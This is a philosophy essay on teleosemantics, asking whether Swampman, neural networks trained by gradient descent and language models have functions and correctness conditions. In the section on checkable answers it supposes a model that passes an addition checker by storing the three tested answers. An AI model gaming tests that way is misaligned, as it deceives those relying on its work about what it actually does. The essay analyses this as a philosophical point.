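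Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, has a related doubt about using selection to explain what individuals do. Natural selection explains how populations change, but mistakes happen in individual animals. If only one of two animals of the same species makes a mistake, we have to look for a difference between them now. This is true of the mistake's cause, since a bee may dance at the wrong angle because of an injury that we couldn't discover by studying its ancestors. But to say that the angle was wrong, we need to know what the dance was supposed to match, and Millikan uses history only to determine that.

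### Functions without a past

If a part's function were whatever it now contributes, a part that contributed nothing could not be malfunctioning. A theory that does not appeal to history therefore needs another way to allow for error. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) examines two attempts to provide one.

Timothy Schroeder bases functions on regulation, such as a body keeping its temperature steady. On his theory, a part has the function of doing something if a system regulates it towards doing that. A visual state represents a square object if the visual system regulates it to match the presence of one. The state can be wrong for a time, but the system must be disposed to change it when it does not match.

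Bence Nanay bases functions on what would help an organism pass on its genes, directly or through its relatives. A heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because pumping would help. He applies this to the representations that directly guide action, such as a representation of a cup's location when someone reaches for it. That representation has the function of carrying information about the cup if doing so would contribute to the organism's fitness.

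Both theories allow for mistakes, but they depend on what some part of the brain would do, which varies with the circumstances. Hundertmark argues that this leads to a dilemma.

Suppose first that content depends on the animal's actual body and surroundings. A blindfolded person's visual system would not correct a mismatch, so on Schroeder's theory her visual states would lose their content. But people can have visual images and hallucinations in complete darkness. On Nanay's theory, an animal with no possible mates might have no representations guiding its movements, because nothing it did could add to its fitness. It would then be unable to act, though such animals do act.

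Suppose instead that only standard conditions count. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve if it were unwrapped, and a blindfolded visual system might similarly keep its disposition to correct mismatches. But this view needs an account of which conditions are standard. Hundertmark argues that they are most plausibly the conditions in which the eyes, muscles and rest of the body work as designed, and that the idea of design reintroduces an appeal to history.

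Theories that appeal to optimal conditions faced much the same difficulty, because they also had to say which dispositions counted without assuming a standard of correctness. Hundertmark does not prove that this choice is impossible without appealing to history. He thinks the most promising way to make it is to let content depend on what systems of a certain type do, instead of on a single creature's dispositions. Swampman's visual system could then share a standard with other human visual systems because it is built like them. But lightning could also have produced a copy of a man with a malformed eye, and we could not tell from physical likeness whether the eye was defective or belonged to a different type.

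Michael Tye suggested in 1998 that Swampman's states could represent whatever they keep track of while he is functioning well in his surroundings. Peters replies with another example, in which C1 wastes energy avoiding harmless, slithery creatures, so on Tye's view her state does not represent them. Then the creatures catch a disease that would kill her. Avoiding them now helps her function well, so her state represents them, although nothing in her brain or behaviour has changed.

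Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, raises similar objections to defining functions by future contributions to fitness. Almost any effect would be useful in some environment, so a theorist has to specify which environment counts, and the obvious choice is the one the animal's ancestors adapted to. Future benefits also cannot help cause what an animal does now.

### A history that begins in the swamp

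Shea allows that a swamp creature can acquire functions. On his account, behaviour can get a function from natural selection, from learning with feedback, or from helping the organism itself to stay alive. Swampman has none of these histories when the lightning strikes, but he soon begins to acquire the last two. He may climb onto the bank, find it warmer than the water and do the same the next time he gets wet. After a day or two he is alive partly because he has been finding food and water. His behaviour now has functions, and the inner states that guide it can be correct or incorrect.

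*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* proposes a similar compromise, in which content depends on structures that persist because of something that gives them a function. Under Garson and Papineau's account of selection among synapses, Swampman could also acquire new functions through learning.

A critic can reply by supposing that Swampman goes to the laboratory sooner, before he has learned anything. She can also ask what millions of years of evolution add for Davidson if a few days are enough for Swampman. Part of the answer is that some behaviour could not get its function within a single life. In some species of spider, the female eats the male when they mate. Approaching her does not help him survive, and he has no chance to learn from the result. His approach has a function because earlier males had offspring by approaching females. A swamp duplicate of such a spider would approach the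 female in the same way, but its approach would have no function.

A short history may also leave complicated contents indeterminate. Swampman could soon have states that represent food or dry ground. But his first few successes at adding would fit both plus and quus, and he has no inherited learning mechanisms whose functions could help decide between them. Shea's theory would not decide between them either, since he limits it to representations simpler than beliefs and desires.

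### What each position costs

Suppose, a minute after the lightning, Swampman sees a cow in the dark and says "horse". The positions differ on whether he has made a mistake.

| Position | Is it a mistake? | The cost |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan, and Papineau in 2022 | No, because he means nothing by it | Two creatures can behave identically when only one of them can be right or wrong |
| Papineau in 2001 | It depends on how we use words like "belief" | Selection history may not be what makes representations correct |
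| Schroeder and Nanay | It can be, if the right conditions set the standard | They have to choose those conditions without relying on history |
| Shea, if we extend his account to speech | Not yet | Correctness begins at no precise moment and may come much later for some words than for others |

Shea's position requires us to give up the least. It keeps a standard that a creature can fail to meet, and that standard comes to apply to Swampman as he lives the way other animals do. The intuition that Swampman thinks from the start, though strong, gives us no way to determine which of his answers would be wrong. Still, anyone who extends Shea's account to arithmetic has to accept that if Swampman were asked to add 68 and 57 as he climbed out of the swamp, "125" would be no more correct than "5".

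## Whether training by gradient descent confers functions

Like Swampman, an artificial neural network has no ancestors that survived by doing what it does. But training has adjusted it many times to improve its outputs. If this history gives the network functions, it may also give its internal states correctness conditions.

Some statements of teleosemantics seem to rule out functions acquired through training. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes the theory as starting from mechanisms whose states guided behaviour that mattered to an organism's reproductive success, and neural networks don't reproduce. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that a theory based solely on evolutionary history will struggle to explain what such systems can represent. But Millikan, Garson and Shea all accept that learning can produce new functions. Whether gradient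 descent does so depends on how it changes a network and on which features of natural selection a function requires.

### Weights, loss and the update rule

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total (Erden and Faltings 2025, *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*). The weights start at small random values.

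During training, a program gives the network examples and compares its outputs with targets stored alongside them. The loss is a number that measures how far the outputs are from the targets, usually averaged over many examples. Gradient descent then changes every weight by the same rule:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent lowers the weight if increasing it would raise the loss, and increases it if doing so would reduce the loss.

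Take a network with two inputs, two weights and one output. In every training example both inputs are 1 and the target is 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the weights start at 0 instead of at random values, and the step size is 0.1.

output = weight 1 × input 1 + weight 2 × input 2
loss = ½ × (output − 1)²
gradient for each weight = (output − 1) × its input

At first the output is 0, so the gradient for each weight is −1 and both weights rise by 0.1. The output is then 0.2, so the gradient is −0.8 and both weights rise by 0.08.

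| Updates so far | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.205 |
| 3 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.488 | 0.131 |
| very many | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that input 1 comes from a detector for the smell of flies and input 2 from a detector for small, dark shapes. Because the smell and the shapes always occurred together in training, both inputs received equal credit, just as nothing in the frog's history separated the fly from its appearance.

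More varied examples would separate them. Suppose training alternates between the original example and one in which only input 2 is 1 and the target is 0. After one round the weights are 0.1 and 0.09, and they eventually settle at 1 and 0.

The words "error" and "target" do not make this account circular. A target is a number stored with an example, and the loss is a calculation on numbers, so we can describe the updates without saying that any output is correct. People often supply the targets, for instance by labelling photographs, and in doing so they rely on what their words mean. That reliance would make the account circular only if we then used the network's functions to explain what people's words mean.

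### Stabilised functions and learning from feedback

Shea's theory applies to training more easily than the others do, because it counts learning with feedback as one of three histories that can give behaviour a function. He calls functions with any of these histories stabilised functions. For learning, an output F is a stabilised function of a system S if producing F contributed to S's disposition to produce F.

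The contribution must also be systematic, so a single lucky accident does not create a function. Shea lists the three histories separately because a more general definition would count too many things as functions. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing has the function of doing F if F is a consequence of its being there and it is there because it does F. By that definition, a leaking gas hose would have the function of emitting gas if it kept leaking because the gas poisoned everyone who came near enough to mend it.

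A network can have stabilised functions if gradient descent is a kind of learning from feedback. Shea's examples of such learning come from people and animals, such as a child who learns to clap because it makes a parent smile. In gradient descent, each change to the weights depends on the difference between the target and the network's own output, which is why the weights in the example rose by 0.1 and then by only 0.08. The network's outputs therefore affect its later dispositions, as feedback requires. One might object that the network is more like someone who learns by imitation, since the training examples contain the answers. But Shea's claim that imitation does not stabilise behaviour in this way applies to imitation without feedback.

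A further difficulty is that the two-weight network never gives exactly the right answer during training. Its output rises from 0.2 to 0.36 and then approaches 1 without reaching it, so past successes cannot explain why it now outputs almost exactly 1. Shea's definition allows for this because it includes learning from outcomes close to F and from the bad results of not producing F. For example, a rat in a water maze learns to reach a submerged platform because it dislikes swimming.

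Shea thinks representation requires more than a stabilised function. The system must also produce the outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. He calls an outcome a task function if it is produced robustly and is either a stabilised function or the result of deliberate design. The two-weight network has no task function, because it has learned to respond to only one combination of inputs. A network that learns to recognise cats from many angles and in different lights is a much better candidate for having one.

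### Training compared with natural selection

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that training is a form of artificial selection that satisfies the requirements of teleosemantics. In their view, the function of a configuration of weights is its role in minimising the loss. Configurations that reduce the network's errors tend to last, just as traits that increase fitness do. They acknowledge that mutations are random while gradient descent moves the weights towards a lower loss, but they think this makes no difference, because both processes optimise something and so give a clear sense of a goal, and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

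Optimisation alone does not confer a function, though. A ball rolling into a valley moves in the direction that lowers its potential energy, but it has not malfunctioned if it gets stuck halfway. A better reason for treating weights differently is that their effects help to explain their later values. A weight affects the output, the output affects the loss, and the loss determines how the weight changes. The slope moves the ball directly, not through any effects the ball has had.

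Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, makes a more detailed comparison. He defines a kind of selection that requires neither a population nor reproduction. A system undergoes cumulative selection if

1. its features vary randomly over time,
2. some of its states last longer than others, and
3. each state lasts about as long as the states just before it, which lets improvements accumulate.

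Arthur illustrates this with a combination lock with 23 letter wheels, adapted from an example by Richard Dawkins. Someone who spun every wheel at random once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to spell a particular phrase. If each wheel stayed still once it showed the right letter, it would take about ten minutes, even with only one lock.

In a neural network, the features under selection are the weights. Training usually changes them partly at random, because each update uses a random sample of examples. Weights that produce a large loss tend to change quickly, while those near a minimum change slowly and so last longer. A small step size keeps each state of the network close to the previous one. Arthur concludes that gradient descent performs cumulative selection on the weights. He includes this case mostly to stimulate ideas and draws no conclusion about proper functions.

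Persistence alone would not support that conclusion. Suppose we add a third input to the two-weight network, and this input is 0 in every training example. The gradient for its weight is always 0, so the weight keeps its starting value throughout training. It lasts longer than the other two weights because it does nothing. Garson's theory doesn't give this weight a function, because on that theory an item has a function only if it outlasts its rivals as a result of something it does.

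### Whether the gradient's steering matters

The most common objection to the comparison with natural selection is that mutations occur whether or not they would help, whereas the gradient steers each change in a helpful direction. Arthur replies that selective breeding also controls variation and still meets the standard conditions for evolution. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a breeder chooses which animals have young but, unlike the gradient, does not make helpful changes more likely to occur.

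A mathematical result gives the comparison better support. Neuroevolution trains a network without calculating gradients, by changing its weights at random and using the loss to decide which changes to keep. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that when the random changes are very small, this method is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise. Averaged over many independent runs, it is equivalent to gradient descent without the noise. In their simulations, the correspondence also appeared with larger changes, for both shallow and deep networks.

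Gradient descent therefore achieves by calculation what selection among small random changes would achieve on average. This equivalence does not settle whether gradient descent confers functions, because defenders of historical theories could say that two ways of reaching the same weights give different functions. They already accept that Swampman and Davidson differ in their functions although they are physically identical.

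A better answer is that Millikan's definition requires the effects of earlier items to help explain why the present item exists, and does not mention random variation. Steering the changes would matter if it replaced that explanation, as it would if an engineer copied the weights from a telephone directory. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to that weight's own effect on the loss, so the effect remains part of the explanation.

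### Rivals and copies

The lack of competitors is a more serious problem. As Erden and Faltings explain, the standard theory treats evolution as a process in populations, but gradient descent can train a single network. On Millikan's view, clouds have no functions because they had no competitors that lacked the relevant trait and did worse. In the example, a weight of 0.1 replaces a weight of 0 without competing with it.

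The gradient does involve a kind of comparison. The first gradient of −1 means that raising either weight by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.01. But the program calculates this without running a network with the higher weight, whereas natural selection depends on what happens to animals that actually exist.

Different methods can also compete within one network. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers return to 0 after reaching a limit, like the hours on a clock. The network first memorised the sums in its training set, so it got those right but did badly on new ones. After 10,000 passes through the training data, it had learned a general method that places the numbers on a circle and adds them there. It then lost the components it had used for memorising. This is closer to competition, because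 the network contained both methods for a time and only one survived. The experiment does not show why the general method won, though. Both methods got the training sums right, so their answers to those sums cannot explain the difference.

Garson's theory requires rivals to affect one another's access to a shared resource. The two weights in the example affect each other. A single input's weight would rise to 1, but with two inputs each weight stops at 0.5, because each reduces the error left for the other to correct. It is debatable whether this remaining error is a shared resource, as water in a pool is. The theory also requires some items to outlast others, but here both weights remain and only their values change. It fits better when training removes one connection's influence and keeps another's, as it did when the examples separated the two inputs.

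Gradient descent is harder to fit to Millikan's copying requirement, even though successive versions of a network could be treated as copies, since each keeps most of the previous version's structure. New hearts exist because earlier hearts succeeded in pumping blood, whereas gradient descent changes a weight because the previous output was wrong, and leaves the weights as they are if the output was exactly right.

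Millikan's notion of a derived proper function gives a simpler answer, which doesn't depend on whether weights compete or whether gradient descent is itself a form of selection. Suppose programmers have kept copying a piece of training software because it produced networks with a low loss. Producing such networks is then one of the software's proper functions, and a particular network has the derived function of producing outputs close to its targets. Similarly, a rat's new aversion gets the function of avoiding soap from the mechanism that produced it. But the software's history depends on what programmers wanted, so the network's function depends on human purposes too.

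### Functions from designers

Designers' intentions can also give a machine a function without any selection, as with a computer's trackpad. Shea's example is a robot that someone designs to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up. Feedback would never reinforce this behaviour, but it is still the robot's function. Shea counts such functions as task functions, but sets them aside when explaining where content ultimately comes from.

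If human intentions get their content from elsewhere, using them to explain a network's functions is not circular. But the network's standard of correctness would then come from its designers. A database entry gets its content from people more directly, since it can represent whatever its programmer intends.

Designers' intentions can also conflict with training. Engineers might want a network to identify poisonous mushrooms, but train it on photographs in which all the poisonous ones happen to be lying on a blue cloth. If the network learns to respond to blue and then labels a poisonous mushroom on grass as safe, it has failed to do what its designers intended. Whether it has failed by the standard of its training history is less clear, because "blue" and "poisonous" fit every training example equally well and only the colour affected its answers. Shea accepts that a system can have conflicting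 functions. For instance, someone could use a glow worm as a switch that turns on the heating after dark, a function it did not get from evolution.

The designers still influence training by choosing the examples and the loss. A dog breeder has a similar influence. If she wants fast dogs but breeds only from the winners at one track, she may get dogs that are good at that track's bends. Her intentions explain why she chose the winners, but what she selected the dogs for also depends on why they won.

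### The right weights by chance

A network could also have suitable weights even if nobody had designed or trained it. Shea considers a simple machine that assembles itself by chance when an earthquake strikes an engineer's workshop. It moves along the workbench and always stops at the same place. Suppose a random event then makes it stop somewhere else. On Shea's view, nothing yet determines whether it has failed at its old task or succeeded at a new one. But if the first place has a power source and the machine has already been recharging there, that history makes stopping elsewhere a failure.

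Suppose the two-weight network's random starting weights happen to be 0.7 and 0.3. Its output is exactly 1, so the loss and the gradients are 0 and training never changes the weights. Before training, the network has no stabilised function on Shea's account. After a thousand examples, its history includes a thousand comparisons with the target, any of which would have led to a correction if the output had been wrong.

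It is not clear that these comparisons contribute to the network's disposition, as Shea's definition requires. Natural selection can maintain a trait without improving it, but it does so by removing harmful mutations that actually occur, and here there was nothing to remove. If small disturbances kept moving the weights and training kept correcting the changes, the case for the network having a function would be much stronger.

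When someone copies a trained network's weights to another computer, the new weights have their values because the old ones did, which is not true of a network that matches the original by chance. On Millikan's account, the copy can inherit functions from the original, provided the original's effects help explain why anyone made the copy.

### Weights, circuits and activations

A network might have a function as a whole, or its parts might have functions of their own. Shea assigns stabilised functions to the outputs of whole systems and explains the parts by their contributions to those outputs. Goldstein and Levinstein assign functions to configurations of weights. Neither account treats a single weight as the basic bearer of a function, and the two-weight example supports them on this point.

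Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays the same. If they start at 0.6 and 0, they finish at 0.8 and 0.2. Training makes them add up to 1, but their individual values also depend on where they started. It therefore makes more sense to say that the pair has the function of producing an output of 1 than to give each weight its own function. Similarly, in a larger network, functions more plausibly belong to circuits (groups of connected units that together carry out a calculation) than to single weights. One example is the circuit that carries out the general method for modular addition.

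Activations are the temporary patterns in a network as it processes an input. Goldstein and Levinstein propose that these patterns refer to things and have truth conditions, while the more permanent weights encode what the network has learned. An activation does not last long enough for training to select it, but it can have a derived function because training has shaped the weights that produce it. Similarly, a bee's dance can have a function even if no bee has performed it before.

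Many networks have layers of units, and the later layers use the activations that earlier ones produce. Training adjusts all the layers to reduce the same loss. This resembles Millikan's requirement that a producer and its consumer have evolved, or learned, to work together.

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, can also adapt to examples in a user's prompt. Erden objects to calling this learning because the adaptation is temporary and leaves the weights unchanged (*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, 2025). Gradient descent cannot directly give a function to the pattern of activity that the examples produce. The pattern could still have a derived function if training gave the model the function of adapting to such examples.

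A network that learns one task and then trains only on another may become much worse at the first, because nothing in the new loss preserves its earlier performance. Erden and Faltings call this "destructive adaptation". Shea allows that a system can have a task function it can no longer perform, so the network's failures at its old task might be malfunctions. If functions depend only on recent selection, as Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith suggested for the emu's wings, the network may instead have lost the old function. Knowing all the network's present weights would not tell us which is right.

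### Selected features and by-products

Training can produce features that have no function. For example, a computer running a network gives off heat, but if the heat never affects the loss, training has not selected the network for producing it. Shea calls such effects "side effects" because they regularly accompany a function but were not a target of the process that stabilised it.

By-products inside a network are harder to identify. Researchers often look for internal features with a probe, a separate program that learns to predict something from a network's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a study by Li and colleagues, who trained a language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. The model learned to predict mostly legal moves. Probes predicted from its activations whether each of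 the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

Even if a probe can recover the board position from the activations, the model may not use any information about the board, because the probe might recover the list of moves and compute the position itself. The researchers therefore changed the activations that seemed to represent particular squares, and the model's predicted moves changed in the way they expected. This is good evidence that the model uses those features when it predicts a move.

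But the experiment shows what the features do now, and a present causal role is not enough for a selected function. We also need evidence that the features reduced the loss during training, and that the weights producing them developed or lasted because of this. Researchers could test this by saving the weights at several stages of training and repeating the intervention at each one. If disrupting a feature makes the model's predictions much worse throughout the later part of training, the feature is probably more than a by-product, because the gradients for the weights that produce it reflect its effect on the loss.

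Even a feature that helps the network may correspond to things that have nothing to do with its success. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives an exaggerated example, in which distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. The brain may use the distances between its patterns, but their match with the asteroids does not explain how the frog catches flies. The paper applies Shea's theory to language models by asking which properties of their outputs caused the changes to their weights, and which merely accompanied those properties. In a network trained on text, a true answer is often also a probable continuation, so which of these properties caused the changes depends on what the loss measured.

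## What a language model's representations would be correct or incorrect about

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, so for a while most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. Someone then asks a language model trained before the move to name the capital of Poland, and it answers "Warsaw". This answer is wrong if the model's task is to state facts, but right if its task is to predict how people would continue a text, because "Warsaw" is still the most likely next word.

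Even if training gives a model's patterns of activity functions, those functions might concern only text. For example, a pattern that occurs whenever a text mentions Warsaw could have a text-directed function, which concerns only which words tend to go together, or a world-directed function, which concerns the things people use those words to talk about, such as Warsaw and Poland.

True answers are usually likely ones too, but on some subjects the more likely answer is false. Williams suggests that "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital. A model's training history may therefore favour the function of tracking truth over that of tracking probability, or the reverse.

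### Information that arrives through text

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and replies in one islander's place. Its replies may include the signal for "coconut", but it cannot connect that signal with coconuts. Bender and Koller think that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

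Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). Drawing on Millikan, Neander and Shea, they set two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about the thing, and selection must have favoured the state for carrying that information.

They think language models easily meet the condition about information. People write as they do partly because of what they have seen and done, so their texts carry information about the world, and a model trained on those texts can learn it. Human thought often relies on equally indirect connections. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it.

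Williams is more cautious, because people often write about things that are absent, long gone or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This matters less for general facts, since people mostly write that a city is a capital because it is one. The condition about selection is harder to meet.

### What pre-training rewards

A language model's first training, called pre-training, consists of predicting text. The model reads part of a passage and gives every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The loss for each prediction is

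loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next word)

Suppose that a developer trains a new model just after the Polish capital moves from Warsaw to Kraków. Of the texts that name the capital, 95 per cent still give Warsaw and 5 per cent give Kraków. The model's average loss on that word is lowest, at about 0.20, if it gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.95 and "Kraków" 0.05. If it reversed these probabilities to favour the true answer, its average loss would be about 2.85, so gradient descent would move it away from the truth.

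Williams concludes that a model that has only been pre-trained has the task of producing probable text. Pre-training doesn't penalise a continuation for being false, so a false but probable one such as "Warsaw" counts as a success.

But a model could have a text-directed task and still contain states with world-directed functions. In another of Williams's examples, a model has to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography. It might start from a representation of the actual capitals and then adjust its answer to include the sort of mistake that person would make. If the Polish capital moved, that representation would be out of date, and the model would misrepresent Poland internally while still predicting the text well.

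Coelho Mollo and Millière give a reason to expect such states. There are far more possible descriptions than situations to describe. A model could memorise the descriptions, or it could track the situation and use it to predict what people are likely to write. Tracking is more efficient, so pre-training should favour states that track situations.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main evidence is Othello-GPT, the model trained on moves from a board game. Nanda and colleagues later found patterns of activity in the model that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Altering these patterns changed the model's predictions, much as in the earlier study. Coelho Mollo and Millière infer that the patterns have the function of tracking the board. They make this argument more tentatively than their argument about later training, and think it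 works best in areas with strict rules, such as games.

The Othello case, however, is a poor guide to the Poland case. A list of Othello moves determines the position on the board even if nobody ever played the game, so the patterns might have the function of tracking a complicated feature of the list itself. Othello also has no equivalent of a country moving its capital without most writers noticing.

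When the facts about Poland differ from the text, only the text affects the loss. A decision by the Polish government to move the capital changes what people write only by changing what they believe. If someone hasn't heard about the move, a model will predict her sentences better by tracking her belief than by tracking the decision. On a theory like Millikan's, a representation's content depends on what its consumer needed. Here the consumers are the model's later layers, which needed a guide to what people would write. That favours the view that the representations are about text or writers' beliefs, unless the model predicted better by representing the capitals themselves.

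Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model would plausibly learn to predict this language well and to produce new text in it. So success at prediction does not guarantee a world-directed function. Pre-training on ordinary text could still produce one, because many patterns in that text depend on what the world is like, and a model might exploit that dependence.

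### Feedback from people

The developers of chatbots usually train a model further after pre-training. This later stage is called fine-tuning, and one common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one.
2. A program uses their choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers as people would.
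3. The language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank answers only by factual accuracy. Training then strengthens the internal states that lead to accurate answers. Those states help because they carry information about the world, so on this view they acquire the function of carrying it. A model can have states with this function and still make false statements. Williams reaches a similar conclusion about the model's task. Pre-training does not penalize an answer for being false, but feedback can. If the model in the Warsaw example was trained with such feedback, its answer is a mistake.

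*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the internal features of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together. On its account, fine-tuning redirects these features towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings, rather than towards the world itself.

The Kraków example supports this view. Suppose that, just after the move, developers collect ratings from people who have not heard about it. These people will approve of "Warsaw" and reject "Kraków", and training will strengthen whatever produces the false answer. The truth of an answer affects training only if it leads someone to approve of the answer. The frog's case is different because a pellet that looks exactly like a fly still doesn't feed the frog.

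However, raters mostly hold their beliefs about capitals because those beliefs are true. If one rater is wrong about Poland and another about Peru, the truth of the answers best explains why so many raters approve of them. This would count in favour of world-directed content on a theory like Artiga's, which looks for the property that explains why the other properties occurred together. This argument does not help with mistakes that nearly all raters share.

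A pupil who learns the capital of Poland at school also gets marks for saying what her teacher believes, but her belief guides other actions too. If she goes to Warsaw to see the parliament and it has moved, her trip fails because of where the parliament is, whatever her teacher thought. On Papineau's account, her belief is about Poland because of this kind of success and failure. A chatbot's answer may also send a user to the wrong city, but the failed trip can affect the model's functions only if some result of it feeds back into training.

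Coelho Mollo and Millière regard helpfulness as a world-directed standard, because whether advice helps depends on what happens when someone follows it. But if raters judge the advice before anyone has tried it, their ratings reflect only whether they expect it to help.

Grindrod objects instead that it would be odd if fine-tuning determined whether states are about something, since pre-training accounts for most of what impresses people about language models. For example, when GPT-3 appeared in 2020, it improved on earlier fine-tuned models.

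This is a poor guide to functions. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any dinosaur flew, and selection for flight gave feathers a new function although much of their structure already existed. The facts about performance have also changed. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in a later essay that fine-tuning has become much more central to what models can do.

### Selection for good text

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, grants that training involves real selection but denies that this selection can connect a model's states with the world. A frog that snaps at the wrong things goes hungry, so a frog's own dealings with the world determine whether it survives. Training selects a language model for producing suitable language. Raters have dealings with the world, but the model receives only a numerical score for its text. Cojocariu therefore thinks that the model borrows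 its connection with the world from the raters and has none of its own.

The point about the number would apply equally to animals. Frogs pass only genes to their descendants, not the flies they caught, and dopamine is the same chemical whether a rat's reward was food or water. On a historical theory, what matters is what the signal depended on.

It also does not seem essential that the system under selection is the one that benefits. People have bred and trained dogs to find truffles, and a dog that digs in the wrong place has made a mistake even if only its owner wanted the truffle. But the dog can smell truffles, and Cojocariu's other argument is that a language model has no comparable contact with anything it writes about.

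Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Gravity there is 0.38 times as strong, so the settlers gradually come to use "heavy" and "light" differently. "Outside" comes to mean a place where people cannot breathe. But the model may keep recommending that people step outside for fresh air, and it will change only when developers train it on texts the settlers have written. He concludes that the model's states vary with text about a world, not with the world itself.

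The example shows that the model's states are slow to change, but it doesn't show that they are about nothing. Someone who has been asleep since before Poland moved its capital has states that don't vary with the facts either, yet she has a false belief about Poland. If the model's advice suits Earth, one could equally say that its states represent Earth and the settlers are using them in the wrong place. Cojocariu needs a further reason to think that a state must respond directly to its subject, since thoughts about uranium or the distant past seem to be counterexamples.

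Adding a camera to the model would not satisfy him either. He holds that before a creature learns words, it has to build its connection with the world through a series of encounters that matter to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a camera isn't enough, but their test is still what training selects, and a model that receives images might represent only patterns of pixels. They see more promise in recent robot-control systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language and records of the robot's movements. At least some internal states in these systems persist because they help to choose actions that have the right effect on the world.

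### Answers that a program can check

Developers also train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code. The reward then need not depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. If the task is to write code that sorts a list, a computer can run the code and compare the result with the correctly sorted list. Code that looks convincing but doesn't work gets no reward. This kind of selection makes it easier to argue for functions that involve more than text, because what the code does when it runs affects how the weights change.

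The standard is still only as good as the check. Suppose a model has to write a program that adds any two numbers, and the checker tries the program on three pairs. A program that stores the three answers will pass. If training rewards such programs as often as programs that add, it has selected the model for passing the tests, and writing programs that add may not be one of the model's functions. More tests would help, but as with plus and quus, a finite set of tests always fits more than one mathematical function.

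For many subjects, a program can check an answer only against something people have written. To grade the answer about Poland, it might compare the model's output with a stored list of capitals. If nobody has updated the list, the program will reward "Warsaw", just as a badly informed rater would.

### Intervening on a model's internal states

Looking inside a model might settle the matter. As they did with Othello-GPT, researchers have changed the internal states of models trained on ordinary text to see how this affects their answers.

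Williams describes a 2024 study in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick gave language models an example question about the capital of France, followed by a question about the capital of Poland. The activity of a model's layer is a list of numbers, or vector. The researchers found that certain layers added a particular vector to the activity coming from the layer before, which changed the model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

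They then took the vector from the question about Poland and added it while the model was processing other countries. This could make the model produce "Beijing" instead of "China", or "Mogadishu" instead of "Somalia". In 37 per cent of cases the intervention had no effect. Often it made the right city more likely without making it the most likely answer. The interventions failed less often on some other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense.

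This is good evidence that the models used the vector to get from a country to its capital. It doesn't show whether the relevant relation was between places or between words. The same operation would work if it led from the word "China" to the word that usually follows "the capital of China is".

Chen and colleagues, in a 2023 study that Williams also discusses, intervened on states that seemed to represent locations. They trained probes to predict a city's latitude and longitude from the activity of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, then moved the activity towards or away from the pattern that the probe associated with the city's real coordinates. Moving it away made the models much less accurate at identifying a city's country, while moving it closer improved accuracy only slightly, perhaps because accuracy was already near its maximum.

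Williams points out that this experiment does not compare geography with the main alternative, the statistics of place names. Cities that are close together may also occur in similar texts. He proposes separately changing how well the model's representations match the actual relation and how well they match the word statistics, using cases where the two differ. For example, Australia often appears in text with Sydney, but its capital is Canberra. If the model depends on the actual relation between countries and capitals, strengthening the match with that relation should improve its performance more than strengthening the match with the word statistics.

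The experimenter first has to decide what counts as better performance. Chen and colleagues counted true answers, although their models had learned only to predict text. On Williams's view, they should have measured how probable the answers were, though truth would be the right measure for a suitably fine-tuned model. The test therefore assumes what the model's task is, but on a historical theory only the model's training can determine that.

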